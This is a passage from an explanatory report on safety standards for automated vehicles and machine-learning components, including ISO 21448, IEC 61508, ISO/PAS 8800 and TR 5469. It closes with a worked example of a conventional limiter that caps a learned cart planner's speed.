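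Nobody can count what is left in area 3 either. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites a published study that improved a pedestrian detector, and the study's first figure shows the updated system missing a partly hidden pedestrian. The preliminary version of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), aimed to shrink area 3 as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". That goal is realistic, but somebody has to decide when the effort is enough.

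### Who decides, and who keeps watching

Under ISO 26262, the person who releases a car relies on an argument about hazards and faults that engineers have identified. Under ISO 21448, they must also judge whether the risk from scenarios nobody has identified is low enough. Road tests help because they can reveal a high rate of such scenarios without anyone having to predict them. The judgement still depends on whether the test routes resemble the places where customers will drive.

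The standard leaves the carmaker a lot of freedom in this decision. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no numerical thresholds. Putze and colleagues find that the standard's binding requirements are few and abstract, and that a company may evaluate every risk without numbers. The carmaker in the example could therefore comply without calculating the 30 million km figure. *The Safety of Autonomy* criticizes goal-setting standards like this one for generally lacking objective criteria for compliance.

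Some of this freedom is justified, since one number could hardly suit both a parking aid and a driverless taxi. But the company that profits from release also chooses the criterion for it, so an outside check matters more. The law provides one in some cases. Putze and colleagues report that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that under German rules for autonomous vehicles, compliance with the standard counts as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

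Suppliers also do some of this work. ISO 21448 has its own version of the safety element out of context, a part that a supplier develops using assumptions the carmaker must check. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) treats path-planning software as such an element. For the pedestrian function, a camera supplier might assume working street lights, and the carmaker would then have to find out how many of its customers' streets have them.

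The largest change in the division of duties comes after the sale. Clause 13, which the 2019 version lacked, requires the carmaker to set up a process for monitoring cars in use and evaluating and resolving problems. Under IEC 61508, a plant's operator keeps the log. Private drivers can't do the equivalent, so the company that released the function must keep monitoring it and checking whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right.

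Suppose 200,000 customers each drive 10,000 km a year with the function switched on. Together they cover 30 million km, the length of the whole test, in less than a week. If the cars only just meet the criterion, they fail to brake for about 200 pedestrians a year and seriously injure ten. The people monitoring the fleet will soon have far better evidence than the people who approved the release had.

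They will have it only if somebody records the events. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian can't report the miss, so the carmaker must rely on indirect signs, such as drivers braking suddenly, and on crash and customer reports. Clause 13 also achieves little unless the people who find a problem can get the function changed or restricted. Robotaxi companies, which operate their own fleets, have already faced decisions about whether to do so.

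### Leveson's criticism

ISO 21448 accepts that a car can cause harm without a fault. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues more broadly in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that traditional safety tools look for failing parts and human errors, whereas many accidents now come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. She proposes treating safety as a problem of control, in which engineers and managers identify the limits a system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure, and make sure that somebody or something can enforce them.

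Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

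The protection worked as designed until the vessel burst, so broken parts explain very little of this accident. Designers and operators all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. Shell had procedures for managing change but did not follow them effectively.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to prevent and maps who or what controls each process, including managers and regulators. Analysts then ask when taking or omitting each control action would be dangerous, and what could cause that to happen. In the pedestrian example, the danger is that nobody brakes. The software may wrongly represent the road as clear, while the driver wrongly believes that the car has detected the pedestrian. The driver could be relying on the software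 to brake even though its designers relied on the driver to step in.

The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is still thin. Leveson describes a comparison at one fertiliser plant, where an experienced team using a traditional method produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. She acknowledges very few scientific comparisons exist. Her criticism applies less to IEC 61508 than to the tools she discusses, because that standard's lifecycle already covers bad specifications, maintenance and management.

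ISO 21448 answers part of the criticism. It covers misuse, confusing displays, interactions between vehicle functions, and information from roadside systems. An annex suggests STPA as a method of analysis. Ahlbrecht and colleagues find that STPA doesn't fit neatly with ISO 21448, because the two use different terms and STPA gives little guidance on describing the driving scenarios that the standard depends on.

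The analysis in ISO 21448 centres on how the vehicle behaves, while STPA can also cover management decisions, such as Uber's choice to put only one operator in each car.

There is also a disagreement about evidence. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the limits rather than by the probability of failure. She thinks it is infeasible to assure the safety of very complex systems after the fact, and wants engineers to design safety in from the start. She is right that 30 million km of driving comes too late to fix a bad concept cheaply. But whoever approves the release needs some idea of how often the finished car will miss a pedestrian, which a control analysis can't provide, so the two approaches work better together than alone.

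### Why the function needs a boundary

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as town streets in daylight or at dusk. Almost every step of ISO 21448 depends on it. The test routes have to represent it, and the estimated rates change with it. For example, Putze and colleagues point out that a car restricted to traffic jams will have a truck in front of it more often than one that drives everywhere.

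A written boundary on a car's operating domain protects people only if something keeps the car inside it. Pilots are expected to avoid extreme weather, but an automated car may have no one to make that choice. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore argues that the definition of safety must include enforcing the boundary, with the automated system responsible by default. ISO 21448 partly addresses this. Its hazard analysis extends beyond the domain, and developers must consider misuse such as a driver switching the system on outside it.

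The standard's scope includes cars that can drive anywhere, but its method is weakest for them. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* concludes that for full automation, the scenarios would implicitly have to cover the real world. Unless the car's function is narrowed, a team can't say which situations its tests should represent, or what share of them it has covered. Thirty million km without an event would then be evidence only about the roads the test cars happened to use.

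ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. DIN dates the start of the project to October 14, 2025. The project reached the working-draft stage on July 3, 2026, and the draft keeps the scope of the 2022 edition. ISO is also extending the approach to diggers and similar equipment in *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which is at the later committee-draft stage.

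## Learned behaviour and the missing specification

Conventional safety software begins with a written requirement. For the reactor's pressure trip, it might be "Close the feed valve when the pressure reaches 8 bar." A programmer turns this into a line of code that compares the pressure with 8, and a tester checks that the valve stays open at 7.9 bar and closes at 8. If an assessor asks why the line exists, the supplier can point to the requirement, and from there to the hazard that led to it.

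Engineers call this *traceability*, and IEC 61508 recommends it from requirements to design, code and tests, and back again. Testers also measure *structural coverage*, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have run. A branch that no test has reached could contain a mistake or do something nobody asked for.

The software rules in ISO 26262 similarly assume that somebody can completely specify what each component must do, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*.

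### What training puts in its place

Suppose the carmaker with the town-driving function trains a pedestrian detector for it. The company collects pictures, and people mark the pedestrians in each one. Engineers choose a *loss function*, a formula that measures how far the model's answers are from those marks. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the model's millions of numerical weights to make the loss smaller, and no one at any stage writes down what a pedestrian looks like.

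ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the international guidance on this subject most closely tied to IEC 61508. India adopted the technical report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Clause 9.2 explains why a learned model is hard to verify.

For a learned model, the training data and loss function replace the formal specification. Because there are no separate statements of what the model should do, engineers can't trace a particular behaviour to a requirement. If a pedestrian detector misses a man in a dark coat, they can't find a faulty line of code or a requirement that it violates.

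Engineers also can't test one safety measure separately from the others. In conventional software, they match each risk from the hazard analysis to one or more measures, and usually design the measures not to interfere with each other. The carmaker might add 5,000 pictures of dark coats at dusk, but nobody can be sure how much the model learns from them. The new pictures could also make it worse at detecting cyclists in daylight, so the team has to repeat its other tests after every addition.

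Structural coverage also loses most of its meaning. In a conventional program, the structure of the code roughly follows the structure of the problem, so the rule about 8 bar has its own branch. A neural network typically performs the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single picture could run nearly every statement in the program and still provide almost no evidence about dark coats. Researchers have proposed instead measuring how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but a tester can't tell from an activated neuron which hazard the test has covered.

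### Could anyone write the specification?

Salay and Czarnecki doubt that anyone could specify "pedestrian" completely. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that description leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Nearly every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but that condition doesn't rule out other objects, such as most dustbins. Writing these conditions in formal logic doesn't help much, because somebody would then have to define a leg or an arm in terms of pixels.

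They propose a *partial specification* instead, a set of conditions that every correct answer must satisfy. For example, an object taller than 8 feet is not a pedestrian, and a pedestrian shifted to the right in the picture is still a pedestrian. Engineers can use these conditions to create more training pictures, check the finished model and reject absurd answers on the road.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, think machine learning gets too much of the blame for incomplete specifications, because developers can't foresee everything that happens on an open road, whatever kind of software they use. They are right about pedestrians, since a handwritten detector would also have gaps. Their argument is less convincing for the reactor, where training can leave out even the parts of a specification that engineers could have written. Chemists could describe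 a dangerous build-up of liquid A quite precisely, yet a model trained on sensor readings would still contain no statement of it that an engineer could trace or test separately.

This supports another of Salay and Czarnecki's proposals, a rule that developers may use machine learning only for requirements that nobody can specify completely. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" would qualify, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" would not, because programmers can meet it with radar or laser sensors and ordinary code. If the car only has to avoid hitting things, the obstacle requirement is enough. But a car that brakes for every obstacle may also brake for a plastic bag.

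### IEC 61508's techniques, one by one

Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists techniques for developing software, and Annex A of TR 5469 uses 19 tables to note how each applies to AI. The annex formally covers only AI technology that can comply with existing safety standards, but many of its notes concern difficulties that also arise with trained models. Its most useful distinction is between the model and the software around it, such as the general libraries that do the arithmetic. The table in this section groups the techniques by how well they still apply to trained models.

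| Result | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over | Black-box tests, boundary values, stress tests, fault trees, impact analysis, version control | They examine inputs and outputs, or manage the work around the software |
| Hold mainly for the surrounding software | Coding standards, strongly typed languages, limits on pointers and recursion, static analysis, 100% branch coverage | They deal with code, but the learned behaviour is in the weights |
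| Fail, at least in part | Formal proof of the whole system, tracing system requirements to a complete specification of the model, stateless design | The system is too large to prove, and nobody can list every case; the annex gives no reason for the last |

Some techniques in the top row have extra requirements. Probabilistic testing requires a target probability and a systematic description of the test set. Engineers who compare two different models to catch errors should also vary the training data, because two models trained without examples of people in dark coats at dusk will probably both miss them.

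*Stateless design*, in which a program stores as little as possible about earlier inputs, is the only technique that the annex describes outright as inappropriate for AI. This is odd, because a detector that processes each picture separately stores nothing about the previous one.

Elsewhere the annex is lenient. It accepts semi-formal descriptions because almost every machine learning paper contains block diagrams, but a diagram of a network's layers doesn't describe what the network has learned. It also marks most forms of traceability as applicable, including the link between a software design and its tests. But its note on safety requirements acknowledges that it is hard to define every case covered by "detect all pedestrians". An engineer can trace that requirement to a folder of test pictures, but the link means little if nobody can say which pictures the folder should contain.

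### The Waterloo studies

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) at the University of Waterloo did a similar exercise for ISO 26262 several years earlier. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, they looked through the ten parts of the first edition for places where the standard should treat a learned component differently from other software. They found five problem areas, including the list of 75 software techniques.

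They sorted the 34 techniques that apply to individual components into three groups. Some, such as fault injection, work as they stand, because testers can break a network's links or change its weights at random. Others need adapting, such as walk-throughs, in which people go through the code step by step. The rest, about 40% of the techniques (roughly 14), have no equivalent in machine learning. One example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. The result assumes that developers use learning only for individual components and connect them with ordinary code.

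The 2018 report covered every software requirement in the standard and counted 83 methods. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the recommended methods would still work despite two obstacles, a missing specification and a model that people can't interpret. They gave recommended methods a weight of 1 and highly recommended methods a weight of 2. For example, if one of two highly recommended methods still works and a third method, which is only recommended, does not, the score is 2 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 40%. They then averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

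| Obstacle | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people can't interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

Both obstacles usually apply to a large neural network, a combination they didn't score. A method that fails under either obstacle should also fail under both, so at most about 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain. These percentages measure how much of the rulebook still applies, not how dangerous the product is. Graydon and Holloway found that little is known about how well such rulebooks work.

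The report also identifies a conflict between ISO 26262 and machine learning practice over failed tests. Under the standard, every software test failure is serious at every ASIL, because programmers can correct any error they know about. Engineers accept a low failure rate only for random hardware failures. Machine learning developers, however, normally expect their model to fail some tests, so someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

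Standards committees have since responded to much of the 2017 list. The most direct response is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

| Problem in 2017 | Later response |
|---|---|
| Hazards without a malfunction, such as an overconfident driver | ISO 21448 covers them |
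| Faults specific to learning, such as bad training data | ISO/PAS 8800 has a model of their causes, and TR 5469 suggests a failure analysis of the training process |
| A training set in place of a specification | ISO/PAS 8800 sets out requirements and a lifecycle for datasets |
| A single model that learns the whole driving task | ISO/PAS 8800 covers all AI methods and has an annex on identifying software units within neural networks |
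| Techniques written for conventional code | TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 both examine which still apply |

These responses are meant to make up for the missing specification with better evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, but none of them restores the specification.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 derives requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their weaknesses. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. In outline, the work goes like this:

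1. Engineers responsible for the whole vehicle analyse the hazards and assign safety requirements to the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 takes this analysis as given.
2. The AI team turns them into more specific AI safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, it should draw on a definition of the possible inputs, the properties the AI needs, safety analyses and any weaknesses found in use.
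3. The team derives requirements for the datasets, then builds and checks them.
4. It chooses a type of model, trains it and tests it.
5. It investigates the errors and assembles an argument that the system is safe enough.
6. If the model can't meet a requirement, the team takes the problem back to the vehicle's engineers. They might restrict where the function works or add a second sensor.

The last step gives the AI team some influence over its own requirements. This is sensible if the carmaker responds to poor results at dusk by limiting the function to daylight, but dangerous if it accepts more missed pedestrians instead. Somebody outside the AI team should therefore have to approve the change.

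ISO acknowledges that it can't give detailed requirements because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly, so it offers principles for building a separate safety argument for each project. Nolte and colleagues complain that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the vehicle's safety requirements to the AI but gives no method for achieving it.

The general wording leaves assessors a lot to interpret. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues (2026) extracted the demands for explanations of an AI's behaviour from four publications, including ISO/PAS 8800. One clause calls for "causal" evidence about data, which they took to include identifying the triggering conditions that the data underrepresent. Their reading is reasonable, but another assessor could choose a less demanding one. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates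 ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that existing standards don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

### From a road crossing to a labelling rule

A method from the University of York gives more detail on how to get from a hazard to data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers add to a written argument that the component is safe and record their assumptions and compromises. AMLAS starts from the vehicle's safety requirements and assumes they are correct.

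Its examples for a pedestrian detector show how the wording changes along the way:

1. **Requirement for the component:** When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position.
2. **Requirement for the model:** The box it draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
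3. **Performance and robustness:** The position must be within 5 pixels, and the model must detect whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must work in the expected lighting and whatever the person's pose.
4. **Data:** The pictures must come from a realistic camera position and cover all times of day, including streets with lamps and country roads lit by headlights.
5. **Labels:** Labellers must mark each pedestrian's position at the point closest to the road.

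Each of these steps gives a tester something definite to check but moves further from what people want. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between the intention and the written requirement a "semantic gap". They also warn that accuracy doesn't measure risk. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph, but both count as one error.

The figure of 0.93 is only an illustration, but suppose it meant that the model missed 7% of pedestrians in each picture. If errors in successive pictures were independent, the model would miss someone in three pictures running about 0.03% of the time (0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07), well within the limit of one missed pedestrian in 1,000 from the earlier dusk example. But a dark coat is equally dark in all three pictures, so the model may well miss the person wearing it every time. Whether 0.93 is good enough therefore depends mostly on how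 the errors are related, which the figure doesn't measure.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal, often in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning by replacing the datasets with plans for training and testing. An independent team writes the plan for the final verification. In the paper's example, a delivery vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out at least 60% of the time, and must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The engineers have to build such requirements into the reward, so whoever designs it decides how much risk the vehicle will take to finish its trip.

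### Checking the data against the hazards

TR 5469 recommends four checks that link the data to the hazard analysis. For the carmaker's detector, they might be:

1. Do the data include every hazardous scenario the analysts identified, such as a pedestrian at dusk?
2. For each scenario, do the test data cover all reasonable variations, such as different coats, backgrounds and walking speeds?
3. Are there enough sufficiently different examples of each variation?
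4. Does the model give the same answer when a picture changes in a way that shouldn't matter?

The second check quickly becomes impossible to complete. If the team describes each picture by ten attributes with four possible values each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. For risks of medium importance, Annex C of the report therefore suggests covering every *pair* of values. The 45 pairs of attributes have 16 combinations of values each, 720 in total, and each picture covers 45 of them. A few dozen well-chosen pictures could cover them all.

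Covering every pair of values may not be enough to catch the dusk hazard, in which the camera misses a dark coat against a dark background at dusk. A test set could contain every pair of these three values and still have no picture with all three. For more serious risks, the report suggests a stricter rule, such as covering every combination of three. Somebody still has to choose the attributes, and a team that doesn't think to record the background can't find this gap.

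Good data also don't guarantee good behaviour. According to the report, a model may fail to learn what a well-designed dataset contains, so data requirements can't fully replace requirements for the model.

### A battery gauge under two standards

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) worked out in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* how an independent assessor could apply ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a real neural network, which estimates how full an electric car's battery is from the battery's voltage, current and temperature. They left out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

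The main danger is that the neural network underestimates the battery's charge. The car might then overcharge the battery, which could overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. To prevent this, a simple conventional monitor measures the voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800.

A monitor can take over all the safety duties only if it catches every dangerous error. Skoglund and colleagues went through the standard's list of sensor failures and assigned some of them to the network. The network's developers need to show, for example, that they can detect an estimate stuck at a plausible value and that the system responds properly to impossible sensor readings.

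They then tested how damaged inputs affect the network's estimates. A computer stores each sensor reading as 64 binary digits, or bits. They fixed one bit at a time at 0 or 1, leaving out the first two, which makes 372 possible faults across the three inputs of voltage, current and temperature. Faults in the voltage changed the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature. But when they fixed bits at 0, the temperature readings changed most and the estimates changed least, so ranking the faults by the size of the sensor error would have given the wrong order.

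These tests show that the network is sensitive to common faults, but they don't establish whether it is safe. Skoglund and colleagues compared the network's estimates under faults with its fault-free estimates, not with the battery's true charge. They set no limit on acceptable error and left testing the monitor for later work.

The training data are a more basic problem. Other researchers had already trained the network, using just six battery discharge cycles. The main hazard arises during charging, so in a commercial product this dataset would fail the first of TR 5469's four checks. Skoglund and colleagues mention the limitation but think their results are still illustrative for charging. That seems fair for a demonstration of how to divide an assessment, but a carmaker that bought such a network would be accepting choices made by people who had never seen the carmaker's hazard analysis.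 *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) raises the related problem that companies deploying language models in cars may have no access to the models' internal characteristics.

### Who has the specifier's control now

In a conventional project, the specifier decides what the software must do. With a trained model, several groups share that decision, and some of them may not think of their work as safety work.

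| Decision | Who probably makes it | Matching duty |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples to include | Data team or outside supplier | AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 require written data requirements and checks against them |
| What counts as a correct answer | Labellers and whoever instructs them | AMLAS requires developers to specify how accurate the data must be, which can include rules for labels |
| Which errors matter most in training | Machine learning engineers | The duties are less developed |
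| How many errors are acceptable | Safety and machine learning engineers | ISO/PAS 8800 covers metrics and thresholds, and AMLAS derives them from the system's safety requirements |

Labelling can greatly affect how many errors a model makes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote and later settled their disagreements through adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels. Labelling mistakes also affect test results, because a model that repeats them will appear correct.

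The loss function has received less attention than data. TR 5469 names it as part of what replaces the specification, but the four checks cover only data. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause and lifecycle for datasets but no comparable heading for the loss function. Salay and Czarnecki had proposed that developers analyse whether the loss function represents safety properly, and this still looks like a good idea. If the loss function penalises a missed pedestrian and a false alarm equally, the engineers have made a safety decision, perhaps without noticing.

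Setting acceptance thresholds moves control away from the user. Hawkins and colleagues observe that society often leaves vague judgements about tolerable risk to an accountable person, such as a driver or a doctor. When a model takes over the task, somebody has to turn those judgements into numbers during design. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts and machine learning developers to do this together.

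The guidance therefore covers most of these decisions, but it attaches duties to tasks more than to particular people. Its force is also limited, because AMLAS and TR 5469 are only guidance and ISO/PAS 8800's requirements are general. IEC 61508's rules on competence and information could fill part of the gap if companies applied them to data work. Whoever writes the labelling instructions would then need to know the relevant hazards, even if the labellers saw only the instructions. TR 5469 also suggests that different teams or organisations could handle the training and test data, much as IEC 61508 separates assessors from designers.

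Annex D of the report shows where data work fits into the older IEC 61508 lifecycle. It matches the phases of that lifecycle with the processes in ISO/IEC 5338, a standard for the lifecycle of AI systems.

| IEC 61508 phase | Matching AI processes |
|---|---|
| Concept | Business or mission analysis; stakeholder needs |
| Hazard and risk analysis | Risk management |
| Software safety requirements | Stakeholder needs; system analysis |
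| Software design and development | Knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation |
| System safety validation | Validation; continuous validation |
| Decommissioning or disposal | Disposal |

Most of the matches are straightforward, which supports the drafters' view that companies can adapt the existing lifecycle instead of inventing a new one. But AI data engineering appears only under software design and development. If the data replace part of the specification, they also belong with the safety requirements. Otherwise, the hazard analysts may finish their work before anyone chooses the data, and a later change to the data may look like an ordinary design decision.

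IEC 61508 allows companies to adapt its lifecycle, so they can correct this themselves by treating the data requirements as safety requirements. Removing the dusk pictures to save money would then need an impact analysis, just as raising the reactor's trip pressure from 8 to 9 bar would.

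## Technology classes, usage levels and conventional safeguards around AI

If a team can't show that a learned model is safe enough, it can redesign the machine so that less depends on the model. For example, a factory might let a neural network plan a self-driving cart's route but rely on a laser scanner and a short conventional program to stop the cart from hitting anyone.

TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, has a scheme for deciding when a team needs to do this. In 2024, its drafters noted that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly banned it. The scheme rates each use of AI by how well engineers know how to assure the technology and by how much the safety function depends on it.

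### Three classes and six levels

The *technology class* describes how far engineers can get with known methods:

- **Class I:** They can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows methods that would fill the gap.

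The *usage level* describes the AI's role.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model that triggers an emergency stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model that diagnoses worn sensors |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An assistant that drafts code for a trip |
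| B2 | A development tool for a function that can't decide automatically | An assistant that drafts code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often a trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on an isolated computer, with limits on its behaviour |

Usage level C also includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The technology class and usage level together determine what the developers can do.

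| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts and an appropriate set of extra requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the table allows only models that have finished learning before they go into use. At level D, a model may keep learning while the machine runs.

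Some of the six usage levels lead to the same result. A network that stops a robot and a model that only diagnoses the robot's sensors get the same entry, although the extra requirements for class II can differ between them. TR 5469 offers the scheme only as an example and leaves those requirements to each project.

The class depends on the application as well as the algorithm, because engineers choose the required safety properties for each application. One component can also contain parts that belong to different classes. The libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

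### Four cases

Suppose the reactor's trip uses a linear model. It multiplies the temperature, the pressure and the time since the stirrer stopped by fixed weights, adds the results and closes the feed valve when the total passes a limit. The trip acts automatically, so its usage level is A1. TR 5469 treats such a model as class I if engineers set the weights from their own knowledge, or if an algorithm learned the weights and engineers then analysed and verified them. A chemist could check this model on paper, for instance by confirming that a longer stirrer stoppage never lowers the total.

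A vision network that stops a robot arm when someone comes close is also at level A1, but it has far too many weights to check this way, so it is class II at best. For class II, the developers consider three stages: collecting data, learning from them and producing outputs. At each stage, they choose the properties they want, find methods for achieving them and set acceptance criteria. For the robot arm, they might require pictures of crouching people in the training data, a limit on missed people in tests and a maximum response time. They must then argue that these criteria together reduce the risk enough. If no known methods would let them make that argument, the network is class III and shouldn't be used for this purpose.

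The boundary between class II and class III is therefore a matter of judgement, and a manufacturer that wants to sell the robot has a reason to choose class II. It would be sensible for somebody independent of the project to confirm the class, as ISO 26262 requires for the hazard analysis behind an ASIL.

A coding assistant that drafts conventional code for the pressure trip is at level B1, because the finished trip closes the valve automatically. The language model behind the assistant is almost certainly not class I, and if it is class III, the table lists no accepted way to use it. That seems too strict, because the assistant produces ordinary code, which engineers can review, trace to a requirement and test as if a colleague had written it. The main danger is that they let the same assistant write the tests, since the code and the tests could then share the same misreading of the requirement.

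The new edition of IEC 61508 offers a more natural way to handle this case. Its software part has new requirements for "off-line support tools" (IEC, 2026), and a coding assistant appears to be one. Its definitions part adds classes for a tool's impact and a term for detecting its errors (IEC, 2026). These additions emphasize what the assistant could get wrong and whether anyone would notice.

The last case is an optimiser that adjusts the reactor's temperature and feed rate to increase output. It runs on a separate computer that can't change the trip's settings. It would still be at level C if it kept the reactor closer to 8 bar, because the trip would have to act more often, and TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as its example of that level. For level D, engineers would also have to control the optimiser's behaviour, for instance with a conventional limit that rejects any pressure setting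 above 6 bar.

### The classes in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes as "software technology classes". The 2025 draft of its general requirements covers class I software without further conditions, and class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. Class III appears only in a note, which allows companies to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs it. A computer could therefore qualify for a SIL even if there is no known way to assure the safety of the model it runs.

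The 2025 draft of the software part states that it applies to class I and, in a separate item, to classes II and III. It refers to TS 22440 for details but does not make it a condition. Taken literally, this wording covers class III software that the general requirements leave out.

This looks like a drafting error. If the document treats all three classes alike, it has no obvious reason to list class I separately, and the two drafts also cite different clause numbers for the same definitions. A class III developer would gain little from the broader wording anyway, because IEC limits its AI requirements to references to outside guidance in the foreword to the software draft.

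IEC registered the final draft of the software part on June 1, 2026, and voting on both that draft and the general requirements closed on November 13. IEC's summaries of the final texts do not resolve the conflict. The summary of the general requirements still describes a clarification of how the scope covers AI, but the list of changes to the software part no longer mentions AI. For now, it is safer to follow the general requirements, because they apply to every part of the standard.

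TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when the comment period closed on April 11, 2026. The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to appear in early 2027. If it does, developers of class II systems may have to comply before they have those examples.

### One cycle of a limited cart

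A developer can still use a class III model by assigning the safety function to another part of the system. TR 5469 favours a system that can tolerate AI failures over one that relies on better AI alone. It describes limiters, back-up controllers and redundant models, which engineers can combine.

A *limiter*, also called a safety cage, restricts what the AI can make the machine do. Suppose the factory's cart has a learned planner that chooses its speed and direction ten times a second from camera images. A conventional program connected to a separate laser scanner is placed between the planner and the motors. Its rule is that the cart must always be able to stop before reaching a person, even one walking straight towards it.

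At speed *v*, the distance this requires is:

*S*(*v*) = *w*(*r* + *v*/*b*) + *rv* + *v*²/(2*b*)

Here *w* is the person's walking speed, *r* is the delay before the brakes act (including the wait for the next scan), and *b* is the braking rate. The first term is how far the person walks before the cart stops. The other terms are how far the cart travels before and during braking. The table assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s².

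| Speed of cart | Person walks | Cart travels | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.4 m | 2 m | 4.4 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.6 m | 0.75 m | 2.35 m |

One control cycle might go like this:

1. The cart is moving at 1 m/s, and the scanner measures an object 2.5 m ahead.
2. The object is a worker in a dark coat. The planner mistakes him for a shadow and outputs a speed of 2 m/s.
3. The limiter calculates that 2 m/s needs 4.4 m, which is more than the space available.
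4. It sends the motors a speed of 1 m/s instead, which needs only 2.35 m.
5. A tenth of a second later, the scanner measures again. If the worker is now closer than 2.35 m, the limiter applies the brakes fully.

The planner's mistake does no harm, and the limiter doesn't need to recognise a person or work out what the planner got wrong.

Control engineers call a function such as *h* = *d* − *S*(*v*), where *d* is the measured distance, a *barrier function*. The cart is in its *safe set* as long as *h* is not negative. In this cycle, *h* is −1.9 m at 2 m/s and 0.15 m at 1 m/s. A heavy cart can't stop the moment somebody appears, so a fixed speed limit would not be enough, and the rule has to keep the cart in a state from which it can still stop.

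This restores much of the usual division of duties. Somebody can write the limiter's requirement in one sentence, a programmer can implement it, and a tester can check that the cart may accelerate to 2 m/s at 4.5 m but not at 4.3 m. The planner's developers can keep improving their model without revisiting the limiter's rule, unless they change something the rule depends on, such as the cart's weight or brakes.

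The limiter also checks every command, so engineers can rate it on the hourly scale for continuous operation without estimating how often the planner will make a dangerous mistake. This strengthens the case for putting the planner at level D, where even a class III model is acceptable.

### What the limiter costs

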